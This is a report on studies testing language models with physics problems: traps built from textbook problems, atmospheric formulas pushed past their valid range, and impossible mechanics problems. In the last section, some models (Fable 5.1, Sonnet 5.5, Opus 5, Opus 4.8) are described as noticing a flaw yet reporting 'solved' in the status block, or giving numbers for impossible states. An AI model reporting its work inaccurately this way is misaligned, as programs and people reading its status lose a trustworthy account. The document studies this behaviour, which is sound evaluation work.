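GPT-5.5 proposed 62 of the 67 traps and was then tested on them. Claude Opus 4.8, which was not tested, reviewed the proposals. There is evidence that models have an advantage on tests they write themselves. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found a bias in machine translation strong enough for each model to rank itself first. Some of that bias came from models grading the answers, but here a program checks the numbers. *Silencer* (2025) also reports self-bias when models write benchmark questions. But authorship alone cannot explain GPT-5.5's low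 Trap Gap, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same gap and proposed none of the traps.

The fairness check is a bigger problem for the comparison. It removes badly worded traps, but it also removes sound ones that the frontier model fell for, and the test is meant to count those errors. Ran, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that both the authorship and the check favour the strongest models. They treat the small gaps for these models as a lower bound on how often the models would make the mistake.

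They argue that the trend still holds because it also appears within model families that had no part in making the traps. An advantage for GPT-5.5 would not explain why the larger Qwen model beats the smaller one, or why DeepSeek V4 Flash does better with thinking on. This is a good answer to the charge of favouritism, although only one pair of models tests the effect of size and only three pairs test the effect of thinking.

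It is a weaker answer to the selection problem, because if a strong model has to solve every trap by careful reasoning, the set will tend to contain traps that careful reasoning can solve. Larger models and models with thinking on could then do better in any family, including Qwen and DeepSeek. The same group, Ran, Zhang and colleagues, later wrote matched problems that did not have to pass this check, and found that neither size nor thinking consistently narrowed the gap on them. The trap results are good evidence that stronger models make fewer of these errors on problems like the 67, but they probably overstate how steeply the error rate falls with capability in general.

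### What happens to the size of the error

The Trap Gap measures the frequency of errors, not their size. Models that keep the same wrong method make errors of the same size, as they did when applying Euler's formula to the stocky column. The four configurations that returned 8.54 m/s for the wind around a high-pressure system all underestimated the speed by 38 percent, regardless of their overall scores.

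Models also share errors on unaltered problems, such as calculating how much the Earth's rotation changes effective gravity. Sixteen configurations attempted this problem three times each, and 27 of the 48 runs gave exactly half the correct value because they treated the Earth as a rigid sphere. Taking the most common answer from several models would have given the wrong value.

Errors vary much more in size when models do not use the same wrong method. In a long cloud-physics calculation, the 12 correct answers all came from the strongest configurations, and the 36 failures ranged over more than 40 orders of magnitude. The failures came from different mistakes at different steps, including missed unit conversions, so they provide little evidence about how models select formulas.

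The models made a wider mix of errors on a problem about an odour drifting from a chimney. The task is to find how far away people can still smell the gas on an overcast night, using Turner's coefficients for how quickly the plume spreads. GPT-5.5 with thinking on used a different published set, Briggs's, and called it Turner's, which gives a distance of about 0.47 km instead of 0.54 km. DeepSeek V4 Pro assumed that the night air was stable, although cloud cover slows the cooling that makes night air stable. Qwen 3.5 397B kept the first factor of Briggs's formula for the plume's width but made up an exponent for the rest. At 500 metres, its version gives a width of about 21 metres, compared with 39 metres from the real formula.

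In this example, the strongest model stayed closest to the right physics. Its answer may not be a physics error, because both sets of coefficients are fits to the same charts. Ran, Ma and colleagues exclude the problem from their statistics for that reason. They chose the example to illustrate the variety of mistakes, so it cannot establish a general relationship between model capability and the severity of errors.

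## Atmospheric science problems set inside and outside a formula's valid range

A trap can be harder than its parent for reasons other than the choice of formula. It may need more difficult mathematics, for example, so a model can notice the change and still fail. In November 2026, Ran, Zhang and colleagues published a test with closer controls, in which each problem has four versions that differ by one sentence. In two of the versions, that sentence gives the model some help. Comparing the versions gives evidence of how often models use the wrong formula and why.

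### One problem in four versions

The test covers 72 mechanisms from atmospheric science and neighbouring subjects such as hydrology and soil science. Each mechanism has a standard formula, a limit to that formula's validity and a replacement formula, all taken from textbooks or research papers. One author checked each against its source, and a second repeated the check independently.

The four versions of a problem are:

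- Inside: the standard formula holds.
- Outside: one quantity has moved past the limit, so the standard formula fails.
- Formula given: the outside problem, plus a sentence that states the correct formula.
- Warning only: the outside problem, plus a sentence saying that the standard treatment does not hold, without naming a replacement.

The two formulas must agree within 2 percent in the inside version and differ by at least 15 percent in the outside version. As in AtmosCoder-Bench, models write programs, and answers within 5 percent of the correct value pass, so either formula passes inside the valid range but only the replacement passes outside it. All four versions contain every number that the replacement needs, so missing data cannot explain a failure. With 20 pairs of values for each mechanism, the test has 5,760 problems.

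### Carbon dioxide, from a small rise to a doubling

Radiative forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre, caused by something such as a rise in carbon dioxide. The IPCC's *Working Group I* report, a survey of climate science by the United Nations' climate panel, gives this approximation:

ΔF = 5.35 ln(C/C₀),

where C₀ is the starting concentration and C the new one. When the rise is small, ln(C/C₀) is close to (C − C₀)/C₀, so the forcing is nearly proportional to the rise:

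ΔF ≈ S(C − C₀), where S = 5.35/C₀.

The test uses this straight line as the standard formula and the logarithm as its replacement. For a doubling from 280 to 560 parts per million (ppm), (C − C₀)/C₀ is 1, so the straight line gives 5.35 W/m², while the logarithm gives 5.35 × ln 2 = 3.71 W/m².

| Rise in CO₂ | Straight line (W/m²) | Logarithm (W/m²) | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 to 290 ppm | 0.191 | 0.188 | 2% |
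| 278 to 426 ppm | 2.83 | 2.27 | 25% |
| 280 to 560 ppm | 5.35 | 3.71 | 44% |

The middle row covers the rise from pre-industrial times to 2025, using concentrations from NOAA's *Annual Greenhouse Gas Index (AGGI)* (2026). The straight line is therefore already a poor approximation for today's atmosphere.

In *Why we get the same forcing for each doubling of CO2*, Romps traces the logarithm to how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared light at wavelengths around 15 micrometres. The atmosphere is already opaque at the centre of this band, so extra carbon dioxide matters mostly at the edges, where absorption weakens by roughly the same factor with each equal step outwards. Each doubling widens the opaque part by about the same amount and so adds about the same forcing.

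The logarithm is itself an approximation. NOAA now multiplies it by a factor that varies slightly with the amounts of carbon dioxide and nitrous oxide in the air. This correction matters little here because the straight line's error is much larger.

### Small particles and other cases

The settling of a very small particle, for which Stokes's law gave 4.16 micrometres per second instead of 7.16, is another of the 72 mechanisms. The replacement multiplies Stokes's speed by a slip correction, which for air is about

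1 + (λ/d)(2.514 + 0.8e^(−0.55d/λ)),

where d is the particle's diameter and λ is the average distance an air molecule travels between collisions. For a particle 130 of these distances across, the correction is only 2 percent. In the example it is 72 percent, which corresponds to a particle about 3.6 of them across.

These are some of the other examples that Ran, Zhang and colleagues give:

| Quantity | What the standard formula leaves out | Standard value | Correct value |
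|---|---|---|---|
| Width of a spectral line in thin air | the motion of the molecules | 0.415 MHz | 18.0 MHz |
| Very soluble gas dissolved in cloud water | the air runs short of the gas | 41,600 nmol/L | 19,400 nmol/L |
| Snow melted by a given amount of heat | the heat needed to warm the snow to 0 °C | 38.9 mm | 28.2 mm |
| Buoyancy of cloudy air | the weight of the liquid water | 10.5 cm/s² | 7.62 cm/s² |
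| Vapour pressure of saturated air after strong warming | the pressure rises faster as the air warms | 33.5 hPa | 42.5 hPa |
| Wind speed shown by a Doppler radar | the highest speed the radar can show | 21.0 m/s | −7.88 m/s |

With the values in the last row, the radar can show speeds only up to 14.4 m/s in either direction. A faster wind wraps around to the other end of the scale, so 21.0 m/s appears as 21.0 − 28.9, or about −7.9 m/s. Overlooking this gives the wrong direction as well as the wrong speed.

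The errors in the table vary greatly in size. The vapour pressure is 21 percent too low, and the line width is too small by a factor of 43.

### Accuracy outside the valid range

All 16 open configurations (nine models, seven of which ran with thinking both on and off) scored 13 to 57 percentage points lower outside the valid range than inside it. On a nearly identical set of problems, with thinking off, GPT-5.5 dropped 12 points, GPT-5.4 dropped 20 and MiniMax-M3 dropped 32.

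Of the wrong answers outside the valid range, 32 to 69 percent were within 2 percent of the standard formula's value, depending on the configuration. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, a larger model than any of the nine, the share was 46 percent. A match this close is strong evidence that the model used the standard formula, because the correct value always differs from the formula's value by at least 15 percent. The true share of wrong answers that came from the standard formula could be higher, since a model that used it but made a unit conversion error would not match.

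Ran, Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the models had trouble with regimes in particular, or with altered problems in general. They used two kinds of altered textbook problems. Regime traps make the usual method invalid, while geometry traps change a detail but leave the method valid. Before running the test, they set a rule with two parts:

- Accuracy on the matched problems had to be at least 20 points lower outside the range than inside it.
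- The loss on regime traps had to be at least 15 points greater than the loss on geometry traps.

In both cases, the 95 percent confidence interval also had to exclude zero. Fifteen of the 16 configurations met the first part, but only Qwen3-8B with thinking on met both.

The second part was difficult to meet with only 38 regime traps, because each estimate was uncertain by roughly 10 to 20 points either way. Four other configurations had differences above 15 points, but their intervals included zero. All 16 differences were positive. On a new set of 54 regime traps, the average difference was 12.7 points, with an interval from 4.4 to 21.3. These results are good evidence that invalidating the method does extra harm on average, but they give little information about how much it harms any one model.

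### Which formulas the models missed

Models tended to fail on the same mechanisms. Among cases where the model could solve the version inside the formula's valid range, the mechanism explained 44 percent of the variation in accuracy on the version outside it. The branch of science had no detectable effect, but with only 11 groups, the comparison could have missed a modest one.

Every open configuration failed on seven mechanisms. One involves a sun photometer, an instrument that measures how much the air dims sunlight. Calculating the air's optical depth (how strongly it dims light coming straight down) requires dividing by the length of the light's path relative to a vertical path. If the atmosphere were flat, this relative length would be 1/cos z, where z is the sun's angle from overhead. At 87° that is 19.1, but the Earth's curvature reduces it to about 15. The flat-atmosphere formula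 therefore makes the optical depth 21 percent too low.

Another of the seven is the forcing from methane, which grows roughly with the square root of its concentration. Methane is now at more than 2.5 times its pre-industrial level, according to NOAA. A straight line fitted to the square-root curve near the pre-industrial level overestimates the forcing by 29 percent at 2.5 times that level.

A third is the vapour pressure of saturated air, which rises almost exponentially with temperature. This relationship is one of the most widely taught in meteorology, so it does not fit well with Zheng and colleagues' suggestion that models do badly on formulas that are rare in training text.

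The failures on the carbon dioxide problem are also hard to explain by rarity. Three small models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral 3 8B) tried each of its 20 versions outside the formula's valid range 64 times, and none got any of its 1,280 attempts right. On the particle problem, Qwen3.5-9B solved all 20 versions at least once, Ministral solved 16 and Qwen3-8B solved one, even though the slip correction it requires is probably less well known than the carbon dioxide formula.

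How the problems supply their data may matter more. Both carbon dioxide formulas use the same three numbers, C, C₀ and S, so the problem has to state the forcing per ppm. A model that multiplies this rate by the rise in concentration uses all the data it was given. The particle problem has to include λ, or the data to calculate it, but Stokes's law doesn't use this information, which could prompt a model to look for another formula.

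Carbon dioxide forcing, methane forcing and saturated vapour pressure were the only mechanisms that all three small models got wrong on every attempt. In each, the standard formula is linear and the replacement is a curve. But the same models coped with the heat radiated by a warm body, where the standard shortcut is also linear. The general law in that case, in which heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, is probably more familiar than the shortcut.

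### Noticing the limit and finding the replacement

A model may fail outside the valid range because it does not notice that the standard formula has stopped working, or because it notices but does not produce the replacement. Ran, Zhang and colleagues gave models different kinds of help to separate these causes:

| Help | Models tested | Accuracy outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| A warning that the standard treatment fails | 16 open configurations | up 0.7 to 8.4 points |
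| A reminder that the model itself judged the formula invalid | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B, DeepSeek V4 Flash | changed by less than 1 point |
| A request to recall relevant formulas first | Qwen3-8B | up 1.4 points |
| The same request | Qwen3.5-9B | up 11.3 points |
| A handbook of 60 formulas, including the right one | DeepSeek V4 Flash, 17 mechanisms | from 23% to 54% |
| Only the right formula | DeepSeek V4 Flash, same 17 mechanisms | from 23% to 97% |

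In the main test, stating the right formula closed most of the gap. Every open configuration then scored between 8 points below and 14 points above its accuracy on the inside version. Some could exceed that accuracy because the inside version doesn't supply a formula.

The warning supplies the same information a model would have if it recognized the formula's limit unprompted, but it helped very little. Recognizing the limit would therefore not have been enough to prevent most of these failures.

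DeepSeek V4 Flash's own judgements support this. When asked alongside each problem whether the standard formula held, it answered "no" for 32 percent of problems outside the formula's valid range and 6 percent of those inside it. It missed most of the violations, but its verdicts were far better than chance. Yet the model often used a formula it had rejected. Among its wrong answers outside the range, 53 percent matched the standard formula when it had judged that formula invalid, about the same as the 52 percent when it had judged it valid.

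These two percentages cover only wrong answers, so they miss any cases where judging the formula invalid led the model to the right formula. The reminder experiment avoids this problem by counting all answers. In both arms, the model first gave a verdict on the formula. In one arm, the next prompt told the model that it had judged the formula invalid and should solve the problem accordingly. In the other, the prompt only asked for a solution.

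Reminders could not change overall accuracy much, because the models rejected the standard formula on only 2 to 18 percent of the problems outside its valid range. The reminder raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy by 2.5 points on the problems where it had rejected the formula (interval −1.9 to 8.4). For Qwen3.5-9B the change was −6.0 points, but the interval was wide (−27 to 15), so a sizeable benefit is still possible.

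The handbook result suggests that models fail not only because they lack the replacement formulas. DeepSeek V4 Flash still failed 46 percent of the problems when given a handbook of 60 formulas that included the right one. The handbook raised its accuracy by 31 points, and giving it only the right formula raised accuracy by another 43, to 97 percent. That second gain can't be credited to the equation alone, because stating a single formula also shows that the standard one is unsuitable and removes the need to choose. Giving a model the handbook together with a warning would show how much of the 43 points comes from not noticing that the standard formula is outside its valid range.

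The 17 mechanisms were also unusually hard. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 23 percent of these problems without help, but about two thirds of the outside problems from a wider set of 70 mechanisms. Missing formulas may account for less of the failure on easier mechanisms.

A model can also learn a formula but fail to retrieve it when a problem requires it. The request to recall formulas raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy by 11 points, even though it added no information. Ran, Zhang and colleagues say they cannot tell from their results whether a model never learned a formula or fails to retrieve it. A simple first check would be to ask each model for the replacement formula without giving it a problem.

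A correct answer also does not prove that the model checked the formula's valid range. The logarithmic formula works for small rises in carbon dioxide as well as large ones, and the slip correction becomes negligible for large particles. A model that always used the more general formula would therefore solve both versions of the problem without checking the range. Always using the general formula is often safer for an engineer, provided that it is available and not too laborious.

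### The effect of size and thinking

The evidence on size and thinking from Ran, Zhang and colleagues is mixed. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between accuracy inside and outside a formula's valid range, with the percentage of regime traps solved for comparison. The number in most model names is the size in billions of parameters. Gemma 4 E4B is the smaller of the two Gemma models.

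| Model | Gap, thinking off | Gap, thinking on | Traps solved, thinking off | Traps solved, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.9 | 12.8 | 71.1 | 93.9 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 57.1 | 54.0 | 21.9 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.5 | 21.8 | 67.4 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.2 | 40.6 | 42.1 | 49.1 |
| Granite 4.2 30B | 40.3 | 35.1 | 17.5 | 54.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 30.2 | 32.2 | 12.3 | 43.0 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 43.9 | not run | 24.6 | not run |
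| Ministral 3 8B | 45.8 | not run | 14.9 | not run |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.3 | 53.1 | 8.8 | 28.9 |

(Qwen3.5-27B attempted 46 traps and the others 38 of the same set.)

In most families, the larger model has a smaller gap. The larger Gemma's gap is about half the smaller one's with thinking off, and less than a quarter with thinking on. The larger Qwen3.5 also has a smaller gap in both settings, while the two Ministral models have nearly equal gaps. But the 8B Granite model loses 10 points less than the 30B with thinking off and 3 points less with thinking on.

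Thinking narrowed the gap for four models, including all three large models tested with it. It widened the gap slightly for Granite 4.2 8B and Qwen3.5-9B, and by 22 points for Qwen3-8B. On the traps, by contrast, thinking raised every model's score, and the larger model in each family always scored higher.

The disagreement arises partly because a gap in percentage points can make a weak model look good. A model that solves 30 percent of the inside problems cannot drop by more than 30 points, even if it fails every outside problem. The largest possible drop grows as the model solves more inside problems.

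The effect appears in Qwen3-8B's results on the traps. With thinking off, the model solved 27.2 percent of the parent problems and 8.8 percent of the traps, a gap of 18 points. With thinking on, it solved 54.4 and 28.9 percent, a gap of 26 points. The gap widened even though the model solved three times as many traps and the loss as a share of parent accuracy fell from 68 to 47 percent. The same arithmetic probably explains part of the widening on the matched problems.

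The rule, set before the test, partly allowed for this by requiring, among other conditions, a minimum accuracy on the parent problems. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B and Granite 4.2 8B each solved only about a quarter of the parent problems and were ineligible. Their gaps of 31 and 30 points are among the smaller ones in the table, but this is not evidence that small models handle regimes well.

For five models, the published figures are enough to express the loss as a share of inside accuracy. These come from the set of 70 mechanisms, with thinking off:

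| Model | Inside (%) | Outside (%) | Gap (points) | Gap as a share of inside accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.5 | 87.1 | 12.4 | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.4 | 78.6 | 19.8 | 20% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 93.0 | 66.5 | 26.5 | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.8 | 68.9 | 28.9 | 30% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 58.7 | 26.5 | 32.2 | 55% |

MiniMax-M3 loses only slightly more than Qwen3.5-27B in points, but its loss is almost twice as large when measured as a share. Measured this way, the error becomes rarer as models improve, which agrees with the trap results of Ran, Ma and colleagues, though GPT-5.5 still fails about one in eight problems set outside the formula's valid range.

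### When thinking leads back to the familiar answer

The arithmetic may not explain everything about Qwen3-8B, because thinking did real harm to other Qwen3 models in a different test. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered 84 mathematics problems and 80 logic puzzles so that the well-known solution no longer worked. These are the percentages of correct answers:

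| Altered problems | Qwen3-32B, thinking off | Qwen3-32B, thinking on | Qwen3-235B, thinking off | Qwen3-235B, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME competition problems | 43.4 | 29.6 | 42.7 | 20.8 |
| Other hard mathematics problems | 47.1 | 30.6 | 53.5 | 23.3 |
| Puzzles | 67.7 | 37.2 | 64.5 | 38.0 |

One puzzle changes the famous rabbit-breeding problem, in which the population follows the Fibonacci sequence, by making the first pair permanently infertile, so the population never grows. A model with thinking on rejected this reading as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary and produced the Fibonacci sequence.

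Limiting Qwen3-32B's thinking to 2,000 tokens (word fragments) raised its score on the altered competition problems from 30 to 51 percent. But it lowered the score on the original problems from 73 to 29 percent, so less thinking does not help on all problems.

These models are now old, and not all of them showed the effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 66 percent on the puzzles with thinking on or off. Jang and colleagues also found that models with thinking on often treated the altered statements as errors to correct. Those statements are odd enough to look like misprints, whereas a carbon dioxide concentration of 560 ppm is not. Thinking also helped Qwen3-8B on the physics traps, so a tendency to return to the usual method while reasoning can't be the main effect there.

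### Frontier models with thinking on

Two frontier models solved nearly all of the 46 regime traps with thinking on. DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy rose from 56.5 percent with thinking off to 97.1 percent with it on, and GPT-5.5's rose from 78.3 to 98.6 percent.

The trap results may overstate these models' ability, however. Both models solved a larger share of the traps than of the unaltered parents (91.3 and 92.8 percent), although the traps are supposed to be harder. If the 46 traps had to pass the same fairness check as those of Ran, Ma and colleagues, the check would have removed problems that such models tend to get wrong.

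Accuracy on the traps can also miss a weakness that shows up on the matched problems. With thinking off, GPT-5.5 solved 78.3 percent of the traps and 79.0 percent of the parents, but it lost 12 points on the matched problems. Gemma 4 31B with thinking on solved 94 percent of the traps it attempted and still lost 13 points on the matched problems. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.5 might also lose some accuracy on the matched problems with thinking on, but Ran, Zhang and colleagues tested them on those problems only with thinking off.

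## Impossible mechanics problems: models that see the flaw and still report a solution

An impossible problem has no right answer, unlike a problem outside a formula's valid range, which a different formula can solve. In October 2026, Yang and Wang published a test of 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. The problems in each pair differ by a single change, which makes one of them impossible. The researchers did not tell the models that a problem could be flawed.

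### A load the beam cannot carry

Take a steel beam that spans 8 metres between two simple supports, with a load P at the middle. The bending moment is largest under the load, where it equals PL/4. Steel can resist only so much bending. At the plastic moment, the whole cross-section has yielded and the beam folds there as if it had a hinge. If the plastic moment is 200 kN·m, the beam collapses when

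PL/4 = 200, so P = 4 × 200/8 = 100 kN.

Now suppose a problem asks for the deflection at 120 kN. The beam collapses before the load reaches that value, so the deflection does not exist and no formula can give it. The usual elastic formula, PL³/(48EI), still gives a reasonable-looking 51 mm for a typical steel beam of this strength (E = 210 GPa, I = 120 × 10⁶ mm⁴). The correct response is that the beam cannot carry the load.

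### A gauge reading that contradicts the mechanics

One of Yang and Wang's problems has a beam 7.8 metres long lying on a bed that pushes up where the beam presses into it but cannot pull the beam down. Loads of 130 kN and 510 kN act 3.7 and 6.2 metres from the left end. Together they act like a single load 5.7 metres from that end. A rigid beam on such a bed lifts at one end if the combined load falls outside the beam's middle third, which here ends at 5.2 metres. This beam also bends, and in the full calculation its left 2.15 metres lift off the bed and the left end rises 3.49 mm.

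The problem also gives a dial gauge reading at the left end. In the valid version, the reading is 3.49 mm upwards, which agrees with the calculation. In the flawed version, it is 2.84 mm downwards, which is impossible for a beam with these loads on this bed.

Four models answered the flawed version in different ways:

- GPT-6-Astra calculated the uplift, pointed out the contradiction and reported "cannot solve".
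- Anthropic's Fable 5.1 wrote that the reading was inconsistent with the bed, ignored it, gave the correct solution for a lifted end and reported "solved".
- Sonnet 5 wrote that the gauge "directly confirms the left end remains in contact", gave numbers for a beam touching the bed along its whole length and reported "solved".
- Haiku 4.5 took the reading as the true movement of the end, built its answer on it and reported "solved".

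### Checking that the problems are impossible

A test like this depends on the flawed problems being impossible and the valid ones having correct answers, but published tests often contain mistakes. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited six leading physics benchmarks, and the models' scores rose substantially after the experts corrected grading errors and repaired or removed flawed questions.

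The 30 pairs come from five families of problems, with six pairs each:

| Problem | What makes the flawed version impossible |
|---|---|
| Steel beam over two spans | the load is above the collapse load |
| Beam on a bed that cannot pull | the gauge shows a lifted end moving down |
| Curved strip clamped at both ends | the strip is too shallow to snap through, as the problem says it does |
| Turbine disk in a spin test | the test speed is above the speed at which the disk bursts |
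| Disk shrunk onto a shaft | the problem says the fit stays tight, but the spin test has loosened it |

Yang and Wang wrote two solvers for each family, using different numerical methods, and kept a problem only if the two agreed to one part in a million on every numerical answer. For example, two methods can establish the collapse load of the 8-metre beam. One considers how the beam could fold. If each half turns through a small angle θ, the load does work P × 4θ and the hinge absorbs 200 × 2θ, so the beam folds at 100 kN. The other finds the largest load whose bending moments stay within the beam's strength, which is also 100 kN. The first method cannot underestimate the collapse load and the second cannot overestimate it, so their agreement proves that 120 kN is impossible.

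Comparing two lengths proves that the flawed versions of the disk-and-shaft problem are impossible. The disk grips the shaft because its hole is slightly too small, but a fast enough spin test stretches the hole permanently. In the flawed versions, the original difference in size is only 70 to 85 percent of this stretch, so the disk no longer grips the shaft after the test.

Both solvers use the same physical theory, so comparing them would not reveal a mistake in that theory. A further check with OpenSees, an established structural analysis program, confirmed every flaw in three families. The two disk families had no outside check.

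### What counts as a rejection

Every reply ends with a short machine-readable block containing the numerical answers and a status of "solved" or "cannot solve". A reply counts as a rejection if its status is "cannot solve" or if it omits a required answer. A model that runs out of time gets no credit. Rejecting a valid problem counts as a false alarm.

A rejection counts even if it does not identify the flaw. *Soohak* (2026), a test of research-level mathematics, gives no credit for a refusal that does not address the flaw. This difference matters for one of the 14 models, gpt-oss-120b, which rejected 10 flawed problems and 14 valid ones, always because the calculation was too hard to do by hand. The other 13 models named the flaw in 275 of their 279 rejections, so a rejection from one of them is a good sign that it found the flaw.

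### Flaws stated in problems marked "solved"

Three recent Anthropic models (Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5) received 90 flawed problems between them and failed to reject 12. All 12 replies stated the flaw, but in 11 of them the model answered a corrected version of the problem and reported the original as "solved".

Eight of the 11 replies ignored the gauge reading and solved the rest of the beam problem. Two replaced an impossible load with the collapse load, and one treated the supposedly tight disk as loose. The remaining reply continued with the impossible load.

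Suppose the question about the 8-metre beam asks what bending moment remains at the middle after unloading. The calculation subtracts the elastic moment, PL/4, from the plastic moment of 200 kN·m. Correcting the load to the collapse value of 100 kN gives 200 − 200 = 0, which is right for an unloaded beam on two simple supports. Keeping the flawed load of 120 kN gives 200 − 240 = −40 kN·m, which such a beam cannot have. Opus 5 kept the flawed load in a problem about a two-span beam and reported 126.0 kN·m. That value is harder to recognise as wrong, because a two-span beam can retain some bending moment after unloading.

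How serious the 11 corrected answers are depends on how they are used. An engineer who reads the whole reply will see that the gauge reading doesn't fit, and might well have set it aside too, but a program that reads only the status will treat the problem as solved. Six of the replies also noted the correction in the data block, while the other five mentioned it only in the surrounding text.

Some tests would count these replies as successes. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) asked models to prove false theorems and counted a reply as a failure only if it tried to prove the false statement. A model that pointed out the error or restored the original theorem passed. By a similar standard, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 would each get credit for recognising all 30 flaws.

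The same three models did worse on a second set of 20 pairs from standard single-topic mechanics, with flaws such as missing data or a structure that cannot stand. They failed to reject 23 of 60 flawed problems and stated the flaw in only 11 of those replies. The seven models that were best at solving the harder problems rejected 94 percent of the flawed problems in the harder set but only 69 percent in the standard set. In 25 of their 43 misses on the standard set, they neither checked for the flaw nor mentioned it. The two sets contain different flaws, so difficulty may not be the cause. One possible explanation is that solving a harder problem requires the model to calculate the quantity that exposes the flaw, such as the collapse load, while an easier problem can be answered without it.

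### Models that did not check, or drew the wrong conclusion

Older and smaller models failed in other ways. The table shows what five Anthropic models did with the 30 harder flawed problems:

| Model | Rejected | Stated the flaw, reported "solved" | Checked, but concluded wrongly | Did not check | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fable 5.1 | 27 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
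| Opus 5 | 23 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3 | 2 | 14 | 5 | 6 |

Haiku 4.5, the smallest Anthropic model in the test, did not check in 21 of the 30.

Opus 4.8 stated the flaw in eight of the problems it failed to reject, but in five of those it still gave numbers for the impossible state, as in the −40 kN·m example. The newer models did this once in 12 misses. The stronger models therefore made fewer and milder errors on these problems. This is better evidence on severity than the two heat-shield derivations, although it comes from one company's models.

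Most of these categories depend on the judgement of AI raters. Two models, GPT-6-Sol and Sonnet 5.5, labelled the replies without knowing which model had written them, and GPT-6-Astra resolved disagreements. The raters agreed closely (kappa 0.89), but all three were also among the models tested, and no human expert checked the labels. Yang and Wang also settled on the three categories of miss after seeing where the raters disagreed. The 11 corrected answers are better supported, because a separate numerical comparison confirmed that their numbers fit a possible version of each problem.

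### Rejection and capability

Yang and Wang measured ability separately by giving the models 25 other valid problems from the same five families. "Recognised" in the table means the model named the flaw, whether or not it rejected the problem.

| Model | Valid problems solved (of 25) | Flawed problems rejected (of 30) | Flaws recognised (of 30) | False alarms (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 25 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
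| Opus 5 | 25 | 23 | 30 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 24 | 28 | 30 | 0 |
| Opus 5.5 | 23 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Fable 5.1 | 23 | 27 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 23 | 29 | 29 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 22 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 19 | 7 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 28 | 26 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 22 | 24 | 3 |
| Sonnet 5 | 13 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 10 | 0 | 14 |

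Models that solve more of the valid problems generally reject more of the flawed ones. The rank correlation is 0.70 (1 would mean the two rankings are identical). But there are large exceptions among mid-ranked models. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of the 25 valid problems and rejected 28 of the 30 flawed ones, while Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected only 7.

Replacing rejection with recognition in the same calculation raises the correlation to about 0.89. The increase comes largely from Opus 5, which recognised every flaw but did not always report it in the status, and from gpt-oss-120b, whose rejections were unrelated to the flaws. Recognising a flaw therefore seems to track ability more closely than reporting it does. But Opus 4.8 recognised far fewer flaws than GPT-5.5, so differences in reporting explain only part of the gap between them.

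Studies of contradictions in mathematics and logic also find large exceptions to the general trend. In the BrokenMath test, models that solved more of the original problems tended to accept fewer false theorems (correlation −0.62), but DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted the most despite having the third-best solving score. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested open models on chains of logical premises and found that the two larger models without reasoning training almost never detected a contradiction. Larger models with that training did better but were still unreliable.

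Yang and Wang kept most of the mechanics problem families because Sonnet 5 had failed trial problems from them, so its low solving score is partly a result of how the problems were chosen. Comparisons between models might differ on other kinds of problems.

### The retest

In the first round, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 each rejected many more flawed problems than the previous version of the same model. Better problem-solving did not fully explain either gap, because most of each gap remained when Yang and Wang counted only pairs in which both versions had solved the valid problem. Yang and Wang repeated the comparison about a day later.

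Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 flawed problems in three earlier runs but 12 in the retest, only three more than Opus 4.8. It still solved 28 of the 30 valid problems. The prompts and the reported model name had not changed. Anthropic may have changed the model behind that name, or Opus 5 may vary more between runs than three runs could show. No one coded the new replies, so it is unclear whether Opus 5 still noticed the flaws. The gap between Sonnet 5.5 and Sonnet 5 persisted, but a usage limit cut the planned comparison from 21 pairs to 10.

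Rejection rates have also risen. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports that Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed disk problems on 11 October and 13 of the same 18 nine days later. Haiku 5.5's rejections rose from 12 to 17.

A single run is therefore a poor basis for ranking two models by how often they reject flawed problems. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 differ by 21 problems, which is more than any of these swings, but GPT-5.5 attempted the flawed problems only once.

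### Offering the status "flawed"

A model that corrects a flawed problem and then solves it may have no accurate status to report. "Cannot solve" seems wrong because the reply contains a solution, and "solved" hides the correction. As part of the retest, Yang and Wang gave four models a different data block with the options "solved" and "flawed". For a flawed problem, they also asked for the type of defect and a one-sentence reason. The rest of the prompt stayed the same.

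In each cell, the first number is for the original format and the second for the new one. "Both correct" counts pairs in which the model solved the valid version and rejected the flawed one.

| Model | Pairs | Flawed problems rejected | Valid problems solved | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 30 | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 30 | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
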